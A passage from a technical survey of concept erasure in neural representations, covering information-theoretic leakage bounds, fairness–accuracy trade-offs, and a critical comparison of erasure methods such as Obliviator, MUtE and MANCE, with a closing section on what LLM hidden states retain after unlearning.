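where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of people in the groups. With 10,000 people in each, this is 0.066 if $R=\sigma$ and 0.30 if $R=2\sigma$. At $R=3\sigma$ it is 3.6, which is useless for a distance that can't exceed 1, and getting it down to 0.1 would take about 13 million people per group.

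The number of coordinates doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects $R$. A vector with 100 coordinates between −1 and 1 can have length 10, so keeping $R=\sigma$ would require noise ten times as large as the largest possible coordinate. Even that much noise would not hide the concept by itself, because two groups at opposite ends of the allowed range would still have a total variation distance of 0.68 after the noise was added. The encoder still has to learn to bring the groups together, and the noise mainly helps the developer check whether it has.

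In the experiments on spirals and drawings, noise greatly reduced the difference between the auditor's result and the fresh classifier's. But it also raised the reconstruction error on the spirals to 1.19, compared with 0.09 and 0.02 for the adversarial methods. Gitiaux and Rangwala also hid gender in census and health-insurance records. Without noise, their certificate was below the gaps that other classifiers achieved, but with enough noise it was above the gaps of all the classifiers they tried.

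On the artificial data, however, the fresh classifier still exceeded the certificate, by 0.13 to 0.08 for the spirals and 0.20 to 0.14 for the drawings. The likely reason is that Gitiaux and Rangwala calculate the certificate by leaving out one person at a time and testing whether the auditor can identify that person's group from everyone else's data. This estimates the auditor's accuracy on new people, which, as for any probe, gives a lower bound on the distance.

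The argument for finite cells gives an upper bound instead. A developer can calculate the distance between the two smoothed densities, using people not used in training, and add the McDiarmid margin, which is 0.017 for 10,000 people per group. The bound holds with 95% confidence for any amount of noise, apart from numerical error in calculating the distance. If the noise is too small for the bell curves around different people to overlap, the calculated distance will be close to 1 even for a perfect eraser.

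## How much usefulness must be given up for a given leakage?

A constant output leaks nothing, so a leakage figure has to be read next to the amount of $X$ that the eraser kept. The **erasure funnel** connects the two. It is the smallest leakage possible for an eraser that keeps at least $u$ bits:

$$L(u)=\min\{\,I(C;Z)\;:\;C\to X\to Z,\; I(X;Z)\ge u\,\}.$$

Information theorists know it as the privacy funnel. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* renames it and takes two bounds from 2017 work by Calmon and colleagues:

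$$\max\{0,\;u-H(X\mid C)\}\;\le\;L(u)\;\le\;\frac{u\,I(C;X)}{H(X)}.$$

An eraser that leaks nothing can keep at most $H(X\mid C)$ bits, and, as noted earlier, leakage raises this limit by at most the number of bits leaked. An eraser that keeps more than $H(X\mid C)$ bits must therefore leak at least the excess, which gives the lower bound.

The upper bound comes from an eraser that releases $X$ unchanged with probability $u/H(X)$ and a blank otherwise. It keeps $u$ bits and leaks a fraction $u/H(X)$ of $I(C;X)$. The best eraser that keeps $u$ bits leaks at most this much, and may leak much less.

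The paper's main text wrongly gives the upper bound, $u\,I(C;X)/H(X)$, as the minimum leakage when some leakage is allowed. The caption of the paper's diagram correctly puts the desirable region along the lower line.

### Releasing the original some of the time

In the four-value example, $X$ carries one bit about gender and one about experience, and releasing $X \bmod 2$ keeps only experience. Suppose the eraser releases $X$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and $X \bmod 2$ otherwise, and marks which one it released.

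The mark is independent of $X$. When the eraser releases $X$, the observer learns the gender for certain, and otherwise learns nothing about it. The leakage is therefore $\varepsilon$ bits and the total variation distance is $\varepsilon$. The utility is

$$I(X;Z)=2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)=1+\varepsilon\ \text{bits}.$$

No eraser with a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$ can keep more. The leakage is at most $\varepsilon H(C)$, so the identity used to derive the ceiling gives

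$$I(X;Z)=I(C;Z)+I(X;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon H(C)+H(X\mid C)=\varepsilon+1.$$

The mixed release also attains the funnel's lower bound. It keeps 1.5 bits and leaks 0.5, whereas the formula that the paper calls the minimum gives a leakage of 0.75 bits for the same 1.5.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* leaves the construction of erasers with some leakage to future work, but the same mixture solves the problem whenever the groups are finite and share no values of $X$. Cutting up the interval from 0 to 1, as described earlier, gives an exact eraser that keeps $H(X\mid C)$ bits. Releasing $X$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and that eraser's output otherwise keeps

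$$\varepsilon H(X)+(1-\varepsilon)H(X\mid C)=H(X\mid C)+\varepsilon H(C),$$

because $H(X)=H(C)+H(X\mid C)$ when $X$ determines $C$. Both bounds above then hold with equality.

The recipient of $X \bmod 2$ already knows whether an applicant has experience, so the additional $\varepsilon$ bits of leakage are entirely about gender. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore raises the utility score without helping anyone whose task has nothing to do with gender.

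Besides the mixture, another eraser on the funnel releases $X \bmod 2$ for everyone, together with a noisy copy of the applicant's gender. If each eraser leaks 0.01 bits, each keeps 1.01 bits, but the total variation distance is 0.01 for the mixture and 0.12 for the noisy copy. A designer who limits the bits leaked has no reason to prefer either eraser, while one who limits the distance would choose the mixture.

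### The best trade-off under a limit on distance

When the groups overlap, the funnel's bounds can be far apart. Rassouli and Gündüz show that the problem becomes much easier if leakage is limited in total variation distance instead of bits. They limit $T$, the average change in an observer's belief about $C$. For a binary concept, $T$ is a fixed multiple of the distance between the groups, so their results also apply to $\varepsilon$-independence.

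If $X$ has two values, the answer is a formula. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the groups before erasure. Then

$$\max I(X;Z)=\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\varepsilon}{d}\Big\}\,H(X).$$

The best eraser releases $X$ with probability $\varepsilon/d$ and a blank otherwise. Suppose $X$ records only whether an applicant has experience, half the women and a quarter of the men have it, and the groups are equally common. Then $d=0.25$ and $H(X)=0.954$ bits. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the firm can release $X$ for only 4% of applicants, which keeps 0.038 bits.

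Rassouli and Gündüz prove the formula by considering what an observer believes about $X$ after seeing each output. Let $p$ be the prior probability of one of its values. An output that raises this probability to a value between $p$ and 1 can be replaced by two outputs, one that leaves it at $p$ and one that raises it to 1. In the right proportions, the replacement keeps the average belief and $T$ the same, because $T$ is linear between $p$ and 1. But entropy is concave, so the replacement lowers the observer's average uncertainty about $X$. The same argument applies between 0 and $p$. So with the best eraser, each output either reveals $X$ or leaves the observer's belief at the prior.

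When $X$ has more than two values, beliefs about $X$ form a triangle or a higher-dimensional version of one. $T$ is linear on each of several flat-sided regions, so by the same replacement argument, the best eraser needs only beliefs at the corners of those regions. Choosing how often each corner occurs is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve to a guaranteed optimum. A binary concept creates at most two regions, but a concept with $k$ values can create up to $2^k$, so the method can become slow. It also requires the exact joint distribution of $C$ and $X$, which a developer with a few thousand embeddings does not have.

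For the three résumé codes, there are four corners. The observer can be certain of code 1, certain of code 2, certain of code 3, or left between codes 1 and 3 in the ratio 4 to 3. The last is what the exact eraser produces by merging codes 1 and 3. Solving the programme gives

$$\max I(X;Z)=0.881+0.690\,\frac{\varepsilon}{0.4}\ \text{bits}\qquad\text{for }\varepsilon\le0.4.$$

The best eraser releases the true code with probability $\varepsilon/0.4$ and the merged version otherwise. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it keeps 1.054 bits and leaks 0.045. Each bit of leakage adds 3.8 bits of utility, compared with one bit in the four-value example. Exact independence required the firm to merge codes 1 and 3, which destroyed some information about the résumé that was not about gender. Allowing a little leakage recovers part of that information.

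The best eraser for a distance limit isn't always the best one for a limit in bits. All four erasers below keep 0.971 bits of the résumé code:

| Eraser | Leakage, bits | TV |
|---|---|---|
| Merge codes 2 and 3 | 0.125 | 0.4 |
| Release the code for 62% of applicants, a blank for the rest | 0.112 | 0.247 |
| Release the code for 13% of applicants, merge codes 1 and 3 for the rest | 0.0235 | 0.052 |
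| Reveal a quarter of the code 1s, merge the other three quarters with code 3 | 0.0219 | 0.1 |

The eraser that releases a blank at random gives the funnel's upper bound and leaks less than the one that merges codes 2 and 3. The third eraser has the smallest total variation distance possible at this utility. The fourth leaks slightly fewer bits than the third, but its distance is almost twice as large.

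Rassouli and Gündüz describe the exact trade-off as an open problem when mutual information measures both leakage and utility, but their solution for leakage measured by distance helps to narrow it. Pinsker's inequality turns a limit on leaked bits into a limit on distance, and their solution then gives an upper bound on utility. If $X$ is the experience of the job applicants above and the firm may leak 0.01 bits, the distance is at most 0.118, so the firm can keep at most 0.45 bits. The funnel's two bounds alone would place the most it can keep between 0.20 and 0.92 bits.

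### Accuracy on a task

Few customers want as many bits of $X$ as possible. They usually want to predict something specific, such as whether a patient has a disease. Let $W$ be the yes/no fact to predict, and let $e_1$ and $e_0$ be a classifier's error rates in the groups $C=1$ and $C=0$. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that every classifier that uses only $Z$ satisfies

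$$e_1+e_0\;\ge\;|\beta|-\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0),$$

where $\beta$ is again the difference between the groups' base rates, the shares of each group with $W=1$.

Within each group, the share of people who get a "yes" differs from the base rate, the share for whom "yes" is true, only if the classifier makes mistakes. The difference is therefore at most the group's error rate, $e_1$ or $e_0$. Between groups, the shares who get a "yes" differ by at most the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)$. Adding these three bounds shows that the difference between the base rates, $|\beta|$, is at most $e_1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0) + e_0$.

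If 60% of women and 30% of men have the relevant experience, exact independence means that the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 0.3, so at least one group has an error rate of at least 0.15. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the sum must be at least 0.2, and with $\varepsilon=0.3$ the bound allows a perfect classifier.

An eraser can reach this limit if $X$ reveals both experience and gender. It could release the true answer for all men and for women without experience, and release "no" for half of the women with experience. Then 30% of each group gets a "yes", and the error rate is 30% for women and zero for men. It could instead release "yes" for 45% of each group, with an error rate of 15% in both. Independence doesn't determine how the errors are divided between the groups. As Zhao and Gordon point out, overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group. If women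 were 5% of applicants and all the errors fell on them, the overall error rate would be only 1.5%.

If $X$ doesn't reveal gender, the eraser may have to give up much more usefulness. Suppose $X$ records only experience, which has two values and depends on $C$, so an exact eraser has to remove everything. The best remaining guess is "no" for everyone, and the error rates add up to 0.9. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the eraser can release the true answer for a third of applicants, which lowers the sum to 0.6, still three times the bound.

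The bound can also be too weak to reveal a real loss of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict from US census records whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women. With no attempt to hide gender, the error rates for men and women added up to 0.275, which is more than the base-rate difference of 0.197. The bound by itself would therefore allow exact independence with no increase in error.

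They then trained an adversary to identify gender from the network's last hidden layer. As they gave the adversary more weight, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.032 while the sum of the error rates rose only to 0.295. Increasing the weight another tenfold reduced the gap only to 0.028 but raised the sum to 0.360. The bound rose by only 0.004, so it can't explain most of that last increase. The heavier weight may have hidden more information about gender from other possible classifiers, or it may have made training worse.

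Zhao and Gordon's theorem shows that the lower limit on the joint error rises as the representation hides the group better. This is weaker than their conclusion that the better the representation hides it, "the larger the joint error", because an eraser whose joint error is well above the limit may be able to hide more without increasing that error.

They also prove that the difference between the two error rates is at most the total variation distance between the groups, plus terms for noise in the task and for disagreement between the groups' best decision rules. Hiding the group can therefore equalise error rates when the task is nearly noise-free and the same rule suits both groups. These conditions evidently did not hold in the census experiment, where the difference between men's and women's error rates fell only from 0.115 at the start to 0.112 with the heaviest adversary.

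### Computing the whole curve

A developer can't tell from a lower bound how far a particular method is from the best possible one. Kozdoba and colleagues therefore compute the lowest achievable error for each limit $\gamma$ on the total variation distance, without training a representation. Their procedure, MIFPO, relies on two simplifications.

1. Within a group, everyone with the same probability of $W=1$ is interchangeable. A vector with hundreds of coordinates can therefore be reduced to one score between 0 and 1.
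2. There is always a best representation in which each output comes from at most one score in each group. If an output combines two scores from one group, the procedure can split it in two and divide the other group's share in proportion. The distance stays the same and the error cannot rise.

So each output pairs one women's score with one men's score. MIFPO estimates the scores with a separate classifier for each group, sorts them into bins, and chooses how much of each bin to send to each pairing. At $\gamma=0$ this is a linear programme similar to optimal transport, the problem of moving goods from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. Here the programme minimises the error from treating two people with paired scores as indistinguishable. For larger $\gamma$ the problem is harder, and the solver that Kozdoba and colleagues use can stop at a solution that isn't the best.

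A lemma in the same paper suggests a simpler method for plain error rates, which all the paper's experiments use. The lemma shows that the curve for representations is identical to the curve for single classifiers with a demographic parity gap of at most $\gamma$. The best such classifier accepts the highest scores in each group, so only the acceptance rates for women and men remain to be chosen. The error is a convex function of these two rates, so an ordinary solver can find the true minimum.

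For example, suppose women and men are equally common and everyone's score is either 0.9 or 0.1. If 62.5% of women and 25% of men have the high score, the base rates are again 60% and 30%. Accepting everyone with the high score gives an error rate of 10% and a gap of 0.375. Each answer changed to reduce the gap adds 0.8 expected errors.

| Limit on TV | Lowest possible error | Lower bound from base rates |
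|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 5% |
| 0.375 or more | 10% | 0% |

The curve becomes flat at 0.375, the parity gap of the unrestricted classifier, rather than at the base-rate difference of 0.3.

Kozdoba and colleagues computed curves for three standard datasets, Health, Crime and Law. On Law, the two groups had similar distributions of scores and the curve was flat, so even exact independence barely reduced accuracy. On Health and Crime, the distributions differed and the error rose as the limit tightened. They also trained the encoders from *Fair Normalizing Flows* on the same data, but these had higher errors than the computed curve and did not cover the full range of distances.

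Two common methods for training fair classifiers also fell well short of the curve on census, criminal-justice and law-school data. One of them adjusts the acceptance threshold for each group, as the best solution does, so its shortfall probably comes from weaker scores or from the fairness criterion it was set to satisfy. The curve is only as accurate as the scores that MIFPO estimates.

These curves describe representations that may use each person's group label. An erasure function uses only $X$, so it can never do better than the curve and may do much worse. In the example where $X$ records only experience, and women and men are equally common, exact independence results in an error rate of 15% with the label and 45% without it.

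### When erasure is cheap and when it is not

Equal base rates make the lower bound zero, but erasure can still raise the error rate a lot if $X$ mixes information about the task with information about the concept. Suppose a blood marker is high in anyone who is infected or pregnant. Half of the patients are infected ($W$) and half are pregnant ($C$), independently of each other. A doctor who diagnoses infection whenever the marker is high is wrong for a quarter of patients. The marker has only two values and depends on pregnancy, so exact erasure removes all the information in it, and the error rate rises to 50%.

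An eraser that also had access to pregnancy status would avoid this loss. It could release the marker for patients who are not pregnant and a coin toss for those who are. Half of each group would get a "high" result, and the error rate would stay at 25%, because the marker doesn't distinguish infected from uninfected pregnant patients. The loss in this case comes from the eraser's limited information about the patient, and measurements that separate the two causes would remove it.

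Erasure can also reduce usefulness without reducing accuracy, because accuracy is a coarse measure. Suppose a disease affects 4% of one group and 2% of another, and no test result raises anyone's probability of having it above one half. The most accurate prediction is "healthy" for everyone, with or without erasure. But a doctor who orders a scan for every patient with a probability above 10% could lose the information needed to choose them.

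More data doesn't help when the task is to predict the concept itself. If $W=C$, the base rates are 100% and 0%, and the error rates must add up to at least $1-\varepsilon$. For example, a representation that hides whether someone is pregnant can't be used to test for pregnancy. Most tasks lie between this case and the flat curve for Law, and the unavoidable loss of usefulness depends on how strongly the best predictions for the task differ between the groups.

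## How small has leakage been made in experiments?

Several recent erasers have reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to chance, which is the accuracy of always guessing the concept's most common value. Only one of these results, on artificial data, is supported by a proof that no information remains. The evidence for the others is that the probes failed to recover the concept, and in two cases the papers' own fairness figures suggest that the probes missed some remaining information.

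### Perfect erasure functions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* first tested its erasers on artificial data with two equally common groups. Each group had a finite set of points in three-dimensional space, and the researchers drew 10,000 samples from each. The groups shared no points, so $X$ contained the full bit of information about $C$.

The measured leakage fell to zero in all three versions of the experiment. When both groups had the same list of probabilities, the eraser also kept $H(X\mid C)$, the most that exact independence allows. When the lists differed, it kept less. The paper measured leakage and utility as V-information, using a small neural network, so the measurements are only lower bounds. But the actual leakage is zero if the eraser uses the true probabilities, because the construction gives both groups the same output distribution. On the same data, LEACE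 kept much of the utility but leaked a lot, while FaRM and KRaM, which train a neural network to erase the concept, hid it but lost most of the utility.

The evidence is weaker for real text. The researchers erased religion, a concept with six values such as Christian, Muslim and Hindu, from vectors for online comments. They call these vectors GPT-4 representations, but the vectors come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model. A neural-network probe found less information about religion than it did after earlier methods. Another network could reconstruct the original vectors about as well as after the other nonlinear methods. Erasing gender from GloVe word vectors gave similar results. The paper plots these results without giving the numbers.

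Each comment vector has 3,072 coordinates, and the researchers had to estimate each group's distribution from a limited sample, so the proof no longer guarantees zero leakage. Their algorithm also takes a set of vectors with their concept labels and returns erased versions of those same vectors, so the experiment provides little evidence about new, unlabeled comments.

### Minimising a kernel measure of dependence

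Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, and the method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* both minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are, such as

$$k(z,z')=e^{-\|z-z'\|^2/(2s^2)}.$$

This score equals the inner product of two much longer vectors, $\psi(z)$ and $\psi(z')$, whose coordinates are nonlinear features of $z$ and $z'$. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between features of $Z$ and features of $C$. For a binary concept coded as 0 and 1, it simplifies to

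$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,C)=\pi^2(1-\pi)^2\,\big\|\mathbb E[\psi(Z)\mid C{=}1]-\mathbb E[\psi(Z)\mid C{=}0]\big\|^2.$$

LEACE makes the two groups' means of $Z$ equal. HSIC is zero only if the groups also have the same mean for every feature in $\psi(Z)$. With the kernel above, those means determine the whole distribution, so HSIC is zero exactly when $Z$ and $C$ are independent.

A small HSIC, however, does not bound the total variation distance. Suppose again that $Z$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability when $C=0$, and always 0 when $C=1$, so the total variation distance is 1. With a kernel width of $s=1$, the squared difference between the mean features is 0.35. With $s=10$, it is only 0.00007, because $-1$, 0 and 1 are almost identical under the wider kernel.

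Training also minimises an estimate of HSIC computed from a finite sample. Obliviator approximates the kernel with between 1,500 and 6,000 random features to save computing time. For any finite list of features, two different distributions can have the same averages, so even a value of zero for this approximation would not prove independence.

#### Obliviator

Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. It trains a small neural network to reduce HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping HSIC high between its output and the original vectors. If labels for a useful task are available, it also keeps HSIC with those labels high.
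2. Among functions of the output that have zero covariance with features of the concept, it finds the ones that vary most closely with what it wants to keep. The values of these functions become the input for the next round.

After linear erasure in a feature space, a classifier that combines the features nonlinearly can still recover the concept. Obliviator is instead designed to make its output independent of the concept under any further transformation.

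Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies with labels for gender and 28 professions. Before erasure, probes predicted gender from BERT's vectors with 99.4% accuracy. Obliviator reduced this to 53.7%, which is chance level because it equals the share of the larger gender group. The best earlier method left the probes 8 percentage points above chance, or 14 points after the researchers had fine-tuned BERT to predict professions. The last part of the erasure was the slowest. Without profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce the probes' accuracy to 70%, but 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to chance.

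The drop in profession accuracy depended on the language model. It was smallest for vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat when Obliviator had access to the profession labels.

A test on tweets shows more precisely how much each level of erasure reduced performance on a useful task, which here was telling happy tweets from sad ones. The vectors came from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis. The concept to be erased was the race of the tweet's author, as inferred from dialect. In the balanced version of the test, each racial group wrote half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones. In another version, one group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. The lower bounds in the table apply to the balanced version and follow from the probe's accuracy.

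| Race probe accuracy | TV at least | Leakage at least, bits | Sentiment accuracy, balanced | Sentiment accuracy, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | – | – | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.189 | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 0.30 | 0.066 | 74.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.0072 | 74.5% | 57.8% |

Hiding race from the probes lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point in the balanced data and by almost 15 points in the skewed data. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to biased estimates of HSIC. The association between race and sentiment would also lower accuracy by itself, as in the earlier examples.

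#### Reconstructing the original with the concept's help

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* objects to using HSIC to measure what an eraser keeps. HSIC is zero under independence, but a larger value doesn't necessarily mean more information, because it also depends on how well the features suit the kernel. The paper therefore uses HSIC only for erasure. To preserve information, it trains a decoder $d$ to reconstruct $X$ from $Z$ and the true value of $C$. The training loss is

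$$\mathbb E\,\|X-d(Z,C)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,C).$$

The decoder receives $C$, so $Z$ doesn't have to encode it. If both terms reach zero, $Z$ is independent of $C$, and $Z$ and $C$ together determine $X$. As shown earlier, an eraser that meets these two conditions keeps $H(X\mid C)$ bits, the maximum.

The theorem assumes that $X$ is a one-to-one function of $C$ and other information $U$ that is independent of $C$. A one-to-one function can be reversed, so $X$ must determine $C$. This again assumes that the groups are disjoint, but real groups may overlap. According to the paper, training may also fail to bring both terms to zero. In a simulation with slight dependence between $U$ and $C$, erasure became only slightly worse.

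The main comparison uses BERT's vectors for the Bias in Bios dataset, with gender as the concept and predicting profession as the useful task. The paper reports a better trade-off between gender leakage and profession accuracy than Obliviator's, even when only Obliviator had the profession labels. The decoder can also convert a vector to another value of the concept, for example when a user gives it the same $Z$ with the opposite gender.

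### Matching the classes with MUtE

Saillenfest's MUtE reshapes every class to match one standard bell curve, without measuring dependence directly. An exact match would mean independence, but mistakes by MUtE's classifier can prevent one.

On artificial two-dimensional data with two equally large classes, the probe's accuracy before erasure was 94% in one test and 81% in another, where the classes overlapped more. These accuracies imply total variation distances of at least 0.88 and 0.62, and at least 0.67 and 0.30 bits of information. After 20 rounds of MUtE, the probe was at chance in both tests. This is surprising for the overlapping classes, because in the earlier one-dimensional example a classifier that was wrong 16% of the time left a distance of 0.27, which would allow a balanced accuracy of 63.5%. Either the additional rounds removed most of the leakage caused by such errors, or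 the probe missed what remained.

Saillenfest also removed gender from GloVe vectors and from BERT's vectors for biographies, race from DeepMoji's vectors for tweets, and religion from GPT-4 embeddings of online comments. The probes were small neural networks from scikit-learn. He reports that MUtE consistently reduced their accuracy to the share of the largest class.

The loss of useful information varied by dataset and method. Profession accuracy on the biographies fell from 80.0% to 70.2%, compared with 55.4% for FaRM and 51.2% for KRaM. Sentiment accuracy on the tweets fell from 75.8% to 71.0%, while the other two methods kept it at about 73%. The erased GloVe vectors matched human judgements of word similarity as well as the originals did (a correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.70). But each word kept only 19% of its closest neighbours, so a single measure of utility can miss large changes.

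### Small steps among natural vectors

MANCE, the method in *MANCE*, relies on a trained probe to find the concept. It assumes that natural vectors lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the vectors have coordinates. An edit that leaves this surface may damage other information. In each round, MANCE edits a vector $x$ as follows:

1. The probe's gradient shows which direction would change its prediction fastest.
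2. The nearest unedited vectors show which directions are natural around $x$.
3. MANCE projects the gradient onto those directions and gives more weight to the ones along which the neighbours vary most.
4. It moves $x$ along the resulting direction, by at most a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

If $\hat d$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$x\leftarrow x-\lambda\,(x\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d,$$

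where $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. A new probe replaces the old one every eight rounds to look for information that the old one missed. This procedure pushes down the performance of a series of probes, so reaching chance would not imply independence. MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then removes the largest differences between the groups' covariances, before the rounds begin.

The researchers tested 13 language models with 0.5 billion to 27 billion parameters, using vectors from the middle layer of each. They erased gender, the safety of an answer, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user). For each concept, they also measured accuracy on a control task, such as predicting profession when gender was erased. The probe was a small neural network with 128 hidden units. The table gives its average accuracy above chance in percentage points. A setting is one model paired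 with one concept. The budget is the largest loss of control accuracy the researchers allowed, and each fraction counts only settings within the budget.

| Method | Leakage, 1-point budget | Settings at chance | Leakage, 5-point budget | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 1.8 | 24 of 39 |
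| MANCE++ without the manifold | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

Gender was the hardest concept to remove without damaging the control task. When control-task performance was allowed to drop by up to 5 points, MANCE++ reduced the gender probe to chance for 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator did so for none.

The zeros in the last row are somewhat optimistic. An iterative method produces a sequence of edited vectors, and the researchers chose the step at which the probe scored closest to chance on the same 2,400 test items they used for the final result. The standard error for that many items is about one point, so small real leakage can easily look like zero at one of many steps. The paper also reports Obliviator's coverage inconsistently, since another of its tables lists only 13 of the 39 settings, not all 39, as within the 1-point budget.

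The paper attributes the gain to the manifold because performance dropped without it. But the comparison also changed the step size, replacing each vector's limit with a fixed $\lambda$ equal to MANCE++'s average. The distance moved is $\lambda\,|x\cdot\hat d|$, so the same $\lambda$ can produce steps of very different lengths in different directions. Some of the performance drop may have come from steps that were too long.

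MANCE++ also performed well on 40 attributes of celebrity photographs represented as CLIP vectors. When the control tasks were the five attributes most strongly correlated with the one being erased, it stayed within a 3-point budget for 34 attributes, compared with 15 for Obliviator. These tests used only 300 images each. Plain accuracy can also miss strong dependence when an attribute is rare, as it did for the résumé codes when nine in ten applicants were women.

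### What the probes missed

Akbari and colleagues showed that measured leakage can depend heavily on the choice of probe. When they trained a single larger network instead of using Obliviator's rounds, neural-network probes did no better than chance, which suggested complete erasure. But a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which classifies each new vector by comparing it with training examples, was right about 80% of the time. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well, which showed that they had previously failed to learn to use information that was present.

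For a probe with accuracy $a$, when the larger group has share $m$, the earlier limit on the gain in accuracy gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)\ge\frac{a-m}{1-m}.$$

If the 80% result was for gender in the biographies, where $m=0.537$, the distance was at least 0.57 and the leakage at least 0.27 bits. The neural networks' accuracy alone would have given lower bounds of zero for both. For BERT's vectors before erasure, the 99.4% accuracy gives a distance of at least 0.99 and leakage of at least 0.94 bits.

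Akbari and colleagues now report the best result from ten probes, made up of three neural networks and seven support vector machines. They also tried random forests and a deeper network, but these found less leakage than the original ten. This makes it less likely that the probes simply failed to train, but no number of unsuccessful probes can give an upper bound on the total variation distance or the mutual information.

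The fairness results for Obliviator and MUtE suggest that both left more gender information than their probes found. Suppose a classifier predicts a person's profession from $Z$ alone. By the data-processing inequality, its predictions for women and men can't be further apart than the distributions of $Z$. Both papers measure the difference between the predictions on Bias in Bios:

| Method | Reported disparity before | Reported disparity after | Implied TV after, at least |
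|---|---|---|---|
| MUtE, BERT | 0.572 | 0.391 | 0.20 |
| Obliviator, BERT | 0.0204 | 0.0147 | 0.21 |
| Obliviator, DeepSeek | 0.0205 | 0.0120 | 0.17 |

The two papers' figures for BERT before erasure differ by a factor of 28, which is the number of professions. Saillenfest therefore appears to add up the differences over all professions, while Akbari and colleagues average them. The last column gives the total variation distance between the predictions, which is half the sum of these differences.

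A distance of 0.20 means that gender could be guessed from the predicted profession alone with a balanced accuracy of about 60%. Plain accuracy would be about 57%, above the 53.7% for always guessing "man". These figures are hard to reconcile with a gender probe that performs at chance, unless the probe was tested on more thoroughly erased vectors. Random variation can't explain the gap for MUtE, because the test set contained about 98,000 biographies. But on a tweet classification task with only two possible answers, Obliviator reduced the disparity from 0.219 to 0.006.

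#### Why one ranking would mislead

Probe accuracy alone is not a reliable way to rank all of these methods, because the minimum distance it implies depends on each group's share of the data. An accuracy of 65% implies a distance of at least 0.30 in a tweet dataset where each racial group wrote half of the tweets, but at least only about 0.05 in another where one group wrote 63% of them.

The results for Obliviator show how much the rest of the setup matters. It reduced gender probes to chance accuracy in its developers' experiments, but not for any of the 13 models in the *MANCE* comparison with a 5-point budget. Both results could be correct, because *MANCE* used different language models, only 7,200 training vectors for each test, a different probe and a limit on the damage to the control task.

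Utility isn't comparable either, because the papers measure it as accuracy on different tasks, reconstruction error or bits of information. SCORE's 0.4% detection rate can't be compared with the other results, because it measures how often a concept appears in generated images. A fair ranking would need the same vectors, training data and strong probes for every method, and would compare leakage at the same level of utility.

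### What hidden states retain after unlearning

*Unlearning* methods change a language model's weights so that it stops producing certain content, such as private facts or hazardous instructions. Developers usually judge these methods by the model's answers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same content in the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes before producing an answer.

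To choose the next token, a word or part of one, the model turns its last hidden state $R$ into a score for every possible token, $WR+b$. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, which stay the same if the same number is added to every score. So if all the entries of $Wv$ are equal for some direction $v$, moving $R$ along $v$ has no effect on what the model writes, and information stored along $v$ isn't visible in the output.

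Let $C$ be the sensitive fact, $Z$ the next token and $K$ the text so far. Let $\mu_C$ be the average position of $R$ along $v$ for each value of $C$, and suppose that the actual position varies around it as a bell curve with variance $\tau^2$. If every entry of $Wv$ is within $\eta$ of the same number, the theorem states, in nats,

$$I(C;R)\ge\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_C)}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(C;Z\mid K)\le\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_C).$$

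$N$ is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a bell curve. The lower bound depends on the hidden states and the upper bound on $W$. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that unlearning can remove all the information from the output while leaving it in the hidden states.

The conclusion is right, but the theorem has two weaknesses. One is that the lower bound is zero when $C$ has only finitely many values, because $\mu_C$ then also has finitely many values and its entropy power is zero. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a binary concept.

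The upper bound doesn't measure leakage either. In the paper's setup, the text so far determines $R$, and the model then picks a token at random using only $R$. Once $K$ is fixed, the token therefore carries no further information about $C$, so the conditional information is zero even if the model prints the secret answer. The theorem also assumes random variation in $R$ that is independent of $K$, which is impossible in this setup.

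A binary example avoids these problems. Suppose the two values of $C$ are equally common, the positions of $R$ along $v$ follow the two bell curves from the earlier example, centred on $-1$ and 1, and nothing else in $R$ depends on $C$. The total variation distance between the hidden states is again 0.68, so an observer who sees the hidden state can guess $C$ correctly 84% of the time. The hidden states contain about 0.49 bits of information about $C$. With $\eta=0.01$, the same calculation that gives the theorem's upper bound limits $I(C;Z)$ to 0.0001 nats. The distance for the next token is therefore at most 0.014, and an observer who sees only that token learns almost nothing about $C$.

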